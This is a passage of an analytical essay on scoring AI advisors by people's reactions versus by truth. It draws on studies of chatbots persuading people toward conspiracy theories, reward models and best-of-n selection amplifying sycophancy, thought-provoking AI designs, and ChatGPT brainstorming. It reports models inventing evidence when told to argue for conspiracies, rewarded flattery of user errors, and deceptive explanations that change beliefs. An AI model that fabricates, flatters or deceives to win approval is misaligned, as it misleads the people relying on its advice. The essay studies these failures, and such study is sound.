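# Judging AI Advisors by the Discussion They Provoke Instead of by Truth

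## What can be measured about an advisor, and how a measure selects

An AI advisor is an AI system whose output a person uses to decide, believe or create something. Examples include a chatbot that gives health tips and a program that proposes research ideas. There are two broad ways to score such a system. A truth measure compares its output with a known answer, a fact-check or a later outcome. A reaction measure scores how people respond to the output (replies, ratings, return visits, changed opinions), whether or not it is correct. Reactions are easy to collect and arrive within seconds, while the truth about a piece of advice may take weeks to emerge, which largely explains why developers use reaction measures so much. A more principled argument for these measures is that advice that makes people think may be worth having even when it is wrong.

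### One conversation, several scores

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to argue for the theory. It did so with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, lowered it to 10%.

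As persuasion, the first conversation was a triumph. As information it was close to worthless.

The experiment had 814 participants and randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against each participant's theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so arguing against a theory was usually the accurate side.

| Score | GPT-4o argued for the theory | GPT-4o argued against it |
|---|---|---|
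| Average accuracy of its claims (0–100) | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Share of plainly false claims | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Average shift in belief towards its side (100-point scale) | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Participants' rating for new information | higher by 0.38 standard deviations | |
| Participants' rating for quality of argument | higher by 0.28 standard deviations | |

An AI model with web access fact-checked the two sides and found a clear difference in accuracy. The difference in persuasion, 11.9 against 12.9 points, could easily be due to chance. The misleading side scored higher on the two ratings, but those ratings are not very stable. Costello and colleagues also pooled all four of their experiments, the last of which used newer models, and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot argued as instructed. In that analysis, a combined rating was 0.23 standard deviations higher for the side arguing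 against the conspiracies.

Measuring public discussion gave yet another result. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. A chatbot that argued against the theory raised the share of people willing to publish a post against it by 22 percentage points. Chatbots that argued for the theory raised the share willing to publish a post supporting it by at most 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. Scoring the advisors by the posts they prompted would therefore have selected the truthful one.

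### The measures and their names

Reaction measures differ enough to need separate names. Generativity is how many further ideas, questions or replies an output sets off. Engagement is how much people interact with a system, for example by replying, talking longer or coming back. Perceived novelty is how new an idea seems to a judge, whether or not it is actually new or works. Persuasion is the change in people's opinions, and approval is what they express in ratings, votes and thumbs-up clicks. The characteristic failure of approval is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or good advice support.

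Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, is a property of the text and fits neither family. It counts true and false claims alike. GPT-4o made about 12 or 13 substantive checkable claims per conversation in each of the first three conspiracy experiments, although the accuracy of those claims varied widely between experiments.

Much advice has no single right answer, which makes its truth harder to establish. In a sample of 50 conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found mostly requests for recommendations (cities to visit, recipes), emotional matters and general questions about politics or morals. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, but nine of those had at least one error, so factual claims are still worth checking.

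A recommendation to visit a city is not true or false, but it rests on claims that are, such as train times and opening hours. Good advice needs accurate premises, but they are not enough. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracies fell to 5.9%, but belief in the conspiracies still rose by 4.6 points on average. A speaker can mislead with true facts by picking suggestive ones and leaving out the context, so a check of the premises has to cover omissions too.

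An advisor's confidence can also be checked. An advisor is calibrated if the statements it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be right about 70% of the time. This works for forecasts and judgment calls if somebody records enough of them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, for one cluster of wrong answers, models assigned close to zero confidence when the answer came from the user and up to 60% when it came from the model.

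Finally, one can measure what happens to people who take the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, against 59.5% in the control group, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. People who found the advice surprising were somewhat more likely to follow it, while how actively they had engaged in the conversation made no detectable difference. These are self-reports after a single conversation, and the link with surprise is only a correlation. Still, a score based on whether people follow advice would have rated GPT-4o highly,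 even though the trial found no lasting benefit to well-being.

The participants in that trial could not see this for themselves because they lacked ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer soon after a decision. A person who gets such feedback has at least a chance of noticing a bad advisor.

### From a score to a different advisor

A score shapes an advisor only through selection, when someone keeps or reinforces the outputs that score best. This can happen during training, while the advisor is answering, or when a company decides which version to release.

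Training usually goes through a reward model, a model that predicts how people will rate or react to an output. Developers need one because they cannot ask a human about each of the enormous number of outputs that training produces. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with a record of which answer a person preferred, and fit a reward *r* to each answer so that

P(people prefer *y* to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)))

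Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then train the advisor to produce answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives its ideal end point: each answer's original probability, multiplied by e^(β*r*) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favours high reward. Developers can also use clicks as training data, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

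In best-of-n, the system generates n candidate outputs, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The advisor itself does not change. The result depends heavily on the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on the benchmark and their results when picking among candidates on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Those tasks have known answers, which a reaction measure does not use.

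An A/B test selects among whole versions of a product. The company shows version A to one random group of users and version B to another, compares the two groups on some number, and releases the winner. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) studies the rule "ship when the proxy moves significantly and upwards" and judges it by its effect on the company's actual goal. The proxy, which is the number being compared, can improve while the goal gets much worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine Bing that gave users very poor results during an experiment. People had to search again and clicked on more advertisements, which raised queries per user by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, so a release rule based on either number would have shipped the bug.

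As a remedy, Kohavi and colleagues recommended another engagement measure, the number of separate sessions each user starts. They reasoned that satisfied people come back. They also recommended keeping the number of queries within a session low, as long as users complete their task. So "engagement" can go up because a product works or because it fails, depending on what the company counts.

### A simple model of selection

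Suppose an advisor drafts n candidate answers. Each candidate has an accuracy and a score, both expressed in standard deviations from the average candidate. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. (This r is a correlation, not the reward *r* above.) A candidate with score s then has an expected accuracy of r × s. The candidate with the highest score has, on average, a score equal to the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, written m(n) here. Hence

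expected shift in accuracy = r × m(n)

The maximum comes from an integral that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, shows how to evaluate numerically:

m(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and the integral runs over all real x. Twelve candidates is realistic, since a system built to change political opinions used that many.

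| Candidates (n) | m(n) | Shift if r = +0.3 | Shift if r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 12 | 1.63 | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.75 | −0.75 |

With 12 candidates and r = +0.3, the chosen answer is on average about half a standard deviation more accurate than a randomly chosen one, or at roughly the 69th percentile of the candidates. With r = −0.3, the chosen answer is at about the 31st percentile. The sign of the correlation alone determines whether selection makes the advice better or worse. At r = 0, selection doesn't change average accuracy, however many candidates there are.

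All of this is illustrative, because nobody measured the 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 would be weak. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a formal treatment of the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, defines a noise-to-signal ratio of √(1/r² − 1), which is about 3.2 for r = 0.3. Selecting on a score that is mostly noise can still move accuracy by half a standard deviation. Each additional candidate adds less, because m(n) never exceeds √(2 ln n), a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyze best-of-n.

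Noise alone cannot make r, the correlation between score and true quality, negative. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) models the score as true quality plus independent normal noise. Under that assumption r stays above zero, so selection still helps a little even when r is tiny. Selection does harm only if judges reward some feature that tends to come with error.

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but real scores can be less regular. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of the result for best-of-n that doesn't need this assumption. Best-of-n changes the frequency of any behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, by n times the covariance between the behaviour and U^(n−1), where U is a candidate's rank by reward, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For large n, U^(n−1) is close to zero except near the very top of the ranking. A few misleading answers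 with extremely high scores can therefore make best-of-n reduce accuracy, even if accuracy and score are positively correlated across all candidates.

### What decides the sign

A single reward model can favor sycophancy on some questions and correction on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief, and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-reward answer from n candidates. Raising n increased sycophancy on the questions where endorsing answers had the higher average reward, and increased correction on the rest.

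How often voters prefer correct answers depends partly on who they are and what they can check. Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote, offers a favourable case in its mathematical questions with definite answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,143 of these questions, using two AI models to establish which answers were right. Correctness and preference correlated at 0.71, but when one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. They made mistakes on complex formulas and on precise calculations with discounts, taxes or square roots.

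Accuracy seems to influence voters less outside mathematics. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 Arena votes on all sorts of prompts, with an AI judge grading accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered more to voters than any other feature, but most of its value lay in avoiding gross errors. They estimate that, other features being equal, an answer graded 7 beats one graded 3 in 73% of comparisons, while a 10 beats a 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60%. About 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, though that share depends on the statistical assumptions.

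Knowledge of a subject helps people judge an advisor's answers, if they are willing to use it. In one conversation in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a user who knew Italian comics well tested the chatbot until it invented something. In another, a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

The more of these five conditions hold in a particular case, the more likely a reaction measure is to make an advisor less accurate.

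1. Misleading candidates exist. Selection can only pick from what the advisor produces. In the fourth conspiracy experiment Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 21%. A system that hardly ever produces the misleading answer leaves little to select.

2. The judges cannot check them. They may lack the knowledge, the time or the motive, or the truth may only come out later.

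3. Falsehood makes the rewarded feature cheaper. Striking evidence is easier to invent than to find, and an idea seems fresher if it need not work. Where honest answers supply the feature just as easily, this condition fails.

4. Selection is strong. Picking the better of two drafts moves accuracy about a third as far as picking the best of 12, and training can push much harder than either.

5. No later filter removes the errors. The filter might be a fact-checker, an editor, a laboratory test or a rule built into the advisor. Even a crude one can matter: the instruction to use only accurate arguments cut GPT-4o's success in promoting conspiracies by about two thirds, and left it roughly as good as before at talking people out of them.

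## AI built to provoke thought instead of giving answers

A colleague can help with a draft by asking where its argument is weakest, even without knowing the subject well. Some researchers want AI systems to ask questions like this. They would judge such a system mainly by the thinking it prompts, which is a reaction measure.

### Sarkar's argument

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) starts from a real exchange between Microsoft's Bing chatbot and a professor of American history who teaches a course questioning the "great white men" view of the subject. The professor asked how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot answered that, by general consensus, Jefferson was a complex and contradictory figure who championed democracy and tolerance but also owned hundreds of slaves and fathered several children with one of them.

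It is hard to say whether that reply is correct. The terms "error" and "hallucination" (made-up AI output) fit a wrong date, but Sarkar argues that they don't work for complex judgements like this one. Historians learn to ask who produced an account and why, which sources they used, and how other accounts of the same events differ. A curious reader without that training may not think to ask these questions, and nothing in the chatbot's reply prompts them to.

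Sarkar then turns to work in general. As AI tools produce more of the text and code, people spend more of their time deciding when to use the tools, framing tasks for them and judging the results. Yet designers still picture AI as an assistant that moves a task along in the direction the user has set. Sarkar traces this picture to nineteenth-century statistics, in which astronomers used methods such as least squares to correct for imperfect measurements and recover the true underlying law. Those methods get closer to a right answer by removing errors, but a question like Jefferson's legacy has no underlying law to recover.

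Sarkar therefore wants some systems to stop aiming at statistical truth and produce "fallible provocations" instead. Such a provocateur prompts the author of a report to consider where the arguments are thin, what they have assumed and whether the work is worth doing, rather than writing the report for them. Its provocations replay human judgements with an element of chance, so some will be poor, but this presumably matters less if the user is meant to argue with them rather than adopt them. The supporting evidence comes largely from education. Sarkar cites work by Gavriel Salomon in which software periodically presented students with questions, such as what image they had formed from a text, and their reading comprehension showed lasting improvement.

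Sarkar says in a footnote that peer review forced the inclusion of the passage on making models more accurate. Sarkar grants that such techniques help where quality can be measured objectively, and that people may think critically more easily if they don't also have to deal with factual errors. But the footnote describes research on correctness as "complementary to, rather than essential for" research on critical thinking.

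Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a fuller reason for this ranking in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*. They think engineers know how to solve the problem of factual errors, through better training, links to reliable tools and software that helps users check the output. They expect another problem to last, which is that a summary can highlight the wrong things without saying anything false, and people tend to accept output without obvious mistakes. They concede that when there is a clear error, the user needs help finding and fixing it rather than a provocation.

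Much of this is persuasive. Asking what GPT-4o had left out of its accurate but misleading arguments for conspiracy theories might have helped where a fact-check could not. But the Jefferson example supports a weaker conclusion than the footnote draws, because thinking critically seems to require correct facts. Whether Jefferson owned hundreds of slaves and whether historians broadly agree about him are both factual questions. The questions historians ask need true answers too, since a reader who asks for the sources and gets invented ones is worse off than before.

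It is also unclear how to tell whether a provocateur works. Sarkar lists benchmark tasks among the things such systems lack. Sarkar and colleagues consider a design successful in the short term when the user thinks more deeply, broadly and comprehensively about AI output, with more self-reflection and confidence. These criteria all describe the user's reaction. Confidence is an odd criterion, since people can grow more confident in a mistake.

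### Provocations in a spreadsheet

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tried the idea on 24 spreadsheet users, who had to pick a shortlist from a table. Half chose among charities' grant applications, aiming to prioritise children, and half chose films for a "family movie night of bad movies". A language model suggested five criteria for each task, such as the size of the grant or a low critics' score, and ranked the rows by the criteria the participant applied.

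Twelve participants, six on each task, also saw a provocation of one or two sentences beside every suggested criterion. For example, the provocation beside the advice to favour larger grants warned that larger grants may not always do more for children and advised considering the project's efficiency and scope. The other twelve saw the same criteria without provocations.

The researchers asked all participants to think aloud, then sorted their remarks using Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks thinking from comprehension and application up to analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They added a category for metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Participants who saw provocations made remarks of every kind. One had not considered that a new charity has no track record. Another noticed an unexamined assumption that impact grows in proportion to grant size.

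So provocations can prompt thought, but this part of the analysis doesn't show how much more they prompt, because it presents only examples that had no counterpart in the group without provocations. The numerical comparisons found little difference.

| Measure | With provocations | Without | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity shortlists (1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 | No |
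| Similarity of film shortlists (1 = identical) | 0.55 | 0.77 | No |
| Total actions in the interface | 155 | 152 | No |
| Reflective thinking, general questionnaire | 3.31 | 3.59 | No |
| Reflective thinking, questionnaire on working with AI | 3.68 | 3.79 | No |
| Considered that the AI could be wrong | 3.5 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Felt that the system provides security | 5.0 | 3.0 | Yes |

*All figures except the action totals are medians.*

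People who saw the provocations were less likely to report having considered that the AI could be wrong. They averaged 3.08 on a five-point scale, against 4.08 for people who did not see them, though the medians were closer. Drosos and colleagues call this surprising and see a possible sign of overreliance on the provocations. Perhaps users assumed that a system that criticised its own suggestions had already checked them. One participant said the provocations let them think less about how to structure the data, although the researchers believed this person had thought about it more.

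These results are tentative. The two questionnaires on thinking had 30 items together, so one or two would differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Three did, all with lower scores when provocations were shown. With 12 people in each group, the experiment had only a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect. The researchers estimate they would have needed about 52 participants for the conventional 80% chance.

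The experiment does not show whether the decisions got better, because the researchers told participants that there was no "correct" solution and did not grade the shortlists. The provocations may have made the lists more varied, but that difference could also be due to chance. The researchers could still have judged part of the task by truth, for instance by checking how many of the chosen charities used their grants for children.

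### ArtBot and Privy

Some participants in the spreadsheet experiment complained about provocations that stated the obvious. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) think the solution is to build provocations from the concepts of a particular field. They draw on two of their own tools.

ArtBot discusses works of art by asking questions. For example, it might ask whether a user's interpretation changes once they learn that the artist worked during a time of revolution. Thirteen people tried it. Privy helps people who develop AI products spot privacy risks at the planning stage, and it phrases possible remedies as questions. Twelve practitioners used a version with a language model and 12 used one without. Both tools make users write down some of their own thoughts before they get more help.

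Participants often paused to consider their own view before going on. Some found this mildly frustrating, while others found the questions engaging or surprising and said they raised points they hadn't explored. These responses are evidence of reflection, not accuracy. With ArtBot, the interpretations themselves may have no accuracy to measure. For Privy, privacy experts assessed the quality and completeness of the plans people wrote with it, which comes close to measuring truth. The 2026 paper leaves out those results and discusses the designs and how people responded to them.

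Its main claim also remains a guess. Neither tool was compared with a version that used generic provocations, and von Davier and colleagues "speculate" that a plain "Why?" would have prompted less reflection. Their observations about expertise raise a more serious concern about fallible provocations. People who knew the subject well sometimes found the questions condescending or redundant, and were more willing to challenge them. Novices sometimes took the system for an expert and may have given its suggestions too much weight. If so, poor provocations would influence novices most, even though they are the least able to recognise them.

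### Questions that improved accuracy

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some participants received no help, some received an AI explanation of the verdict, and some received the same information phrased as a question. The questions made people significantly better at recognising flawed logic than either the explanations or no help. According to a project page from MIT Media Lab, where the researchers did the work, the questions also made people keener to check other sources.

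Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the items. The statement claims that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and its stated reason is that Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was later repealed. The AI system's question was whether one bill's failure to lead to equality of opportunity means that other government actions cannot lead to it either.

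The question nearly gives away the answer, because whoever wrote it had to know that the argument fails and where. The system in this experiment was always correct, so its questions always pointed toward the right answer. The result therefore favours phrasing correct information as a question, which is nearly the opposite of treating correctness as optional.

The 2010 bill in the example became the Equality Act, which was still in force when the study appeared. A participant could answer the question correctly and still come away with the false belief that the act had been repealed. The experiment tested whether people could judge if a conclusion follows from its premises, and they can get better at that without learning which premises are true.

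### Owners who wanted something weird

Some people run AI systems for reasons other than getting help with a decision. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another while their human owners configure and steer them. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*.

One interviewee was watching to see if "something novel happens" and hoped his agent might "come up with an original thought". He deliberately gave it no narrow task and instead fed it books and long conversations. A second interviewee had connected his agent to an investment analysis system. He also wanted points he hadn't thought of, but they had to be "grounded" because he meant to use them in his own investment decisions. A third valued consistency and wanted no unpleasant surprises.

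The researchers measured novelty by converting each post into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content. One score is the average distance between the posts an agent wrote in the same week, which is zero if the posts are identical and rises as they differ more. Another compares an agent's posts with the most similar posts by other agents. Made-up claims can raise these scores as easily as real discoveries. The agents of the first two owners both ranked at the 98.8th percentile for variety among their own posts, although only one of those owners might lose money because of a false post.

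In the survey, owners chose up to three of nine qualities by which they judged their agents. Originality came first overall, with 58.5%.

| Quality the owner chose | Agents with more varied posts | Agents with less varied posts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, variety or a distinctive point of view | 68.6% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy and reliability | 37.1% | 61.1% |

The difference in originality only just reaches statistical significance, and the difference in accuracy does not. The limit of three choices also made owners who picked originality less likely to pick accuracy, because they had one fewer choice left. The owners were unusual too, since the survey covered only agents that were more distinctive than the typical one, and the interviewees were all men, mostly with technical backgrounds. The researchers had told several interviewees that their agents stood out, which may have made them think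 of novelty.

Novel agents also got more replies. Across 28,798 agents, the rank correlation between an agent's distinctiveness from other agents and its reply rate was 0.33, adjusted for community and week. Communities with a larger share of novel agents in a given week also had slightly more varied posts from everyone else, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't establish cause. These agents did well by the standard of generativity. Lai and colleagues did not measure whether the posts were true. Truth hardly matters to an owner who only wants to be surprised, or in brainstorming, where people expect to discard most of the ideas, but it starts to matter once someone acts on a post.

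### Provocations with false premises

Questions have the advantage of asserting little. Someone who reads that larger grants may not do more good can disagree and move on. One participant in the spreadsheet experiment praised the word "may" because it left the decision to the user. Users can base a decision directly on a false answer, whereas a poor question will often waste only a minute of their time.

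But a question can have a false premise. Suppose ArtBot asks how a revolution changes the meaning of a painting that the artist finished twenty years before it. The user may think hard, write an interesting paragraph and still come away misinformed. Many provocations are statements rather than questions, and these can be false too. According to one note in the charity task, the dataset contained no geographical data. If that had been wrong, a user who believed it might have dropped a usable criterion.

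Such mistakes may be common. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that looks for fallacies in online comments and gives readers questions and search queries to make them think further. Its fallacy detection is 84% accurate on average, a figure the developers included in their description of the tool for users. If this rate held for fallacious and sound comments alike, and 20 in 100 comments contained a fallacy, the tool would correctly flag about 17 of those 20 and wrongly flag about 13 of the other 80. More than four in ten of its flags would then lead readers to look for a fallacy that isn't there.

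It is uncertain how much harm an AI does by asking misleading questions. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 589 participants, found that people believed false headlines more when an AI system backed its wrong verdict with a deceptive explanation than when it gave the wrong verdict alone. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. The experiment tested explanations, and questions may well be less persuasive. Still, giving people reasons to think about did not protect them when the reasons were false.

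Counting the thoughts a provocation prompts would not reveal any of this. Drosos and colleagues observed that even provocations participants judged irrelevant made them think analytically, because they had to work out what was relevant. This is plausible, since most people have had a useful argument with someone who was wrong, but it means a bad provocation can score as well as a good one. Selecting for reflection would then fail to remove provocations with false premises, and would favour them if false premises are more startling than true ones.

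A small change to the experiment by Danry and colleagues would test this. The researchers could make the system misjudge some of the statements, chosen at random, and base its questions on those misjudgments. They would then record both how much people reflected and how often they judged the logic correctly. Microsoft similarly warns designers that using such questions to keep people from relying too heavily on AI can backfire, and advises them to test the technique in context with the system's actual users.

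## Brainstorming with ChatGPT: rated ideas and repeated ideas

Errors do little harm in brainstorming, because most of the ideas get discarded. Researchers usually score the ideas with a reaction measure, asking other people how creative the ideas seem.

### Higher ratings for ChatGPT's ideas

*An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity* (Lee and Chung, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind. Participants had to come up with a creative gift for a teenager, a toy made from everyday objects, a new use for unwanted household items, or an innovative dining table. Some used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), some used Google and some had no help, though not every experiment included all three groups. Each participant submitted one idea.

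Laypeople and business experts rated the ideas without knowing which group had produced them. The three experts each had at least five years' experience in business, product management or consulting, as the science news service Scimex reported in *Struggling with a creative task?* The creativity score in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) was the average of originality (how original, innovative and creative an idea seemed) and appropriateness (how practical, effective and useful it seemed).

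Pett (2025) reports in *ChatGPT's Creative Side* that ideas made with ChatGPT were rated 15% higher on average. They still rated higher when the task had many constraints or seemed to call for empathy. The advantage was largest for ideas that improve on something familiar, and smaller for radically new ones. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the original code on the original data and got the same results, with effects ranging from 0.32 standard deviations (small) to 1.88 (very large).

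The participants seem to have added little to ChatGPT's ideas. Judges rated the ideas about equally creative whether or not people had modified them. In one experiment, Prochazka and colleagues also found no sign that ChatGPT users who spent longer on the task had better-rated ideas (the correlation was −0.08). So the experiments mostly compared ChatGPT's ideas with people's, and are weaker evidence about how people think with ChatGPT's help.

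Lee and Chung think ChatGPT did well partly because it presents ideas more articulately. Raters respond to the description as well as the idea. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, examined nine collections of product and service ideas and found that longer descriptions got higher creativity ratings, with an overall correlation of 0.34. The correlation between length and people's stated intention to buy was only 0.14. Experiments confirmed that extra length raises creativity ratings even when it adds nothing of substance.

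### Nine toys with the same name

Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton business school compared the ideas from these experiments with one another, using a Google tool that scores how close two texts are in meaning. They also counted "unique concepts", each an idea or cluster of ideas that overlaps with nothing else in the set (Axios, *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap*, 2025).

In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with other ideas, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas in the comparison group were unique.

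Across the five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. The comparisons are not independent, since they all draw on the same five experiments, but the pattern also held when the researchers measured similarity in other ways. One experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because its task left so little room for variety that everyone's ideas were alike anyway. A broader meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimates that working with AI reduces the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, though from only six measurements.

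Ratings and diversity can move in opposite directions because a judge scores one idea at a time. A judge who sees one Build-a-Breeze Castle may find it charming, and will notice the repetition only when comparing it with the other ideas. Suppose ten people working alone produce ten different ideas that average 6 out of 10, with the best rated 8. With ChatGPT, all ten submit the same idea, rated 7. The average rises by a point, but a company choosing among them now has one option instead of ten, its best option has dropped from 8 to 7, and it has no alternative if that idea turns out to be impossible to make.

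Each of the ten people acted reasonably, since each improved their own entry. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found the same pattern in short stories and compared it to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains while the range of stories narrows.

The procedure probably increased the overlap, because participants worked separately, often typed similar prompts and submitted one idea each. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that repeated sessions produce fewer distinct ideas because they all draw on the same distribution. One person who asked a chatbot for fifty ideas and told it not to repeat itself would get more variety than fifty people who each asked for one.

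### Four hundred products for students

In a larger study, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) measured both the quality and the diversity of ideas. In a 2021 course, before chatbots could have influenced their ideas, 50 MBA students had proposed products that would appeal to college students and sell for $50 or less. The researchers randomly selected 200 of these ideas and had GPT-4 generate 200 more from the same instructions. For half of GPT-4's ideas, they also showed it six past student ideas that had been well received.

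College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". The researchers converted the answers to percentages (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100) and averaged about 20 ratings per idea. A separate panel rated novelty "relative to other products you have seen".

| | Students (200 ideas) | GPT-4 without examples (100) | GPT-4 with examples (100) |
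|---|---|---|---|
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the top 40 by purchase intent | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average perceived novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity between ideas (1 = identical) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas, and the students supplied the other five. GPT-4's ideas seemed slightly less novel than the students' and were much more similar to one another. This similarity came mostly from their topics rather than their writing style, since 80 to 90% of the gap in similarity remained after the researchers had another model rewrite all 400 ideas in a uniform style.

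Polished writing does not explain the lead in purchase intent either. When GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, purchase intent rose by just 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Creativity ratings like those in Lee and Chung's experiments depend more on length than purchase intent does, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of polished writing on them.

The loss of diversity is partly fixable. Terwiesch and colleagues scored diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas, which gave the students 0.77 and the original GPT-4 0.59. GPT-4 Turbo, released a year later, reached 0.76. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models matched that score, as did GPT-4o when it wrote in the voice of randomly chosen characters, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. GPT-4o scored only 0.45 when each idea came from a fresh session, which supports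 Meincke's explanation of the castles. Newer models did not always score higher. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.50 because it kept proposing desk organisers. The newest model in the comparison dates from February 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

As one attempted remedy, the researchers told GPT-4o to take 100 ideas and make each one bolder, twice over. Diversity instead fell to 0.58, because GPT-4o made many of the products seem novel by adding the same features, often a scent.

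### What the ratings leave out

The instructions for the 2026 study said that a product need not exist yet or be clearly feasible. One of GPT-4's ideas was the "CollegeLife Multifunctional Chair", a light, portable chair with built-in storage that turns into a desk, a lounge chair or a bed. Many students would presumably buy it for under $50, if a company could make it for that price. The panel rated a one-paragraph description, and nobody built, costed or safety-tested the product. The novelty panel didn't search for existing products either, and compared each idea only with what they had already seen.

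Purchase intent also isn't a sales forecast. The same 200 student ideas averaged about 40% with the first panel and about 56% with the panel that judged the rewritten versions. They may have looked weaker to the first panel next to GPT-4's ideas, or the second panel may have been more generous. This doesn't undermine comparisons within a panel, but the percentages themselves mean little.

The best defence of purchase intent is that it has some connection to the market. Terwiesch and colleagues call the average intent of target customers the best indicator of future value. They cite Kornish and Ulrich's *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, which compared ratings of raw ideas with later sales on Quirky, a website where a community developed household products. But those products had all gone on sale, which means somebody had already found a way to make them, so their sales can't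 show how well ratings work for ideas that nobody can build.

A single creativity score hides further trade-offs. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) had people and seven language models invent product features, sometimes by borrowing from an unrelated object such as a cactus. Judges rated originality, feasibility, usefulness and investment-worthiness separately, and borrowing could raise one rating while lowering another. The models' ideas seemed more original than people's, the reverse of the result for GPT-4's student products, so it would be rash to generalize about whether people or models are more original. The feasibility ratings were only laypeople's impressions of short descriptions.

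### Only the best idea has to be good

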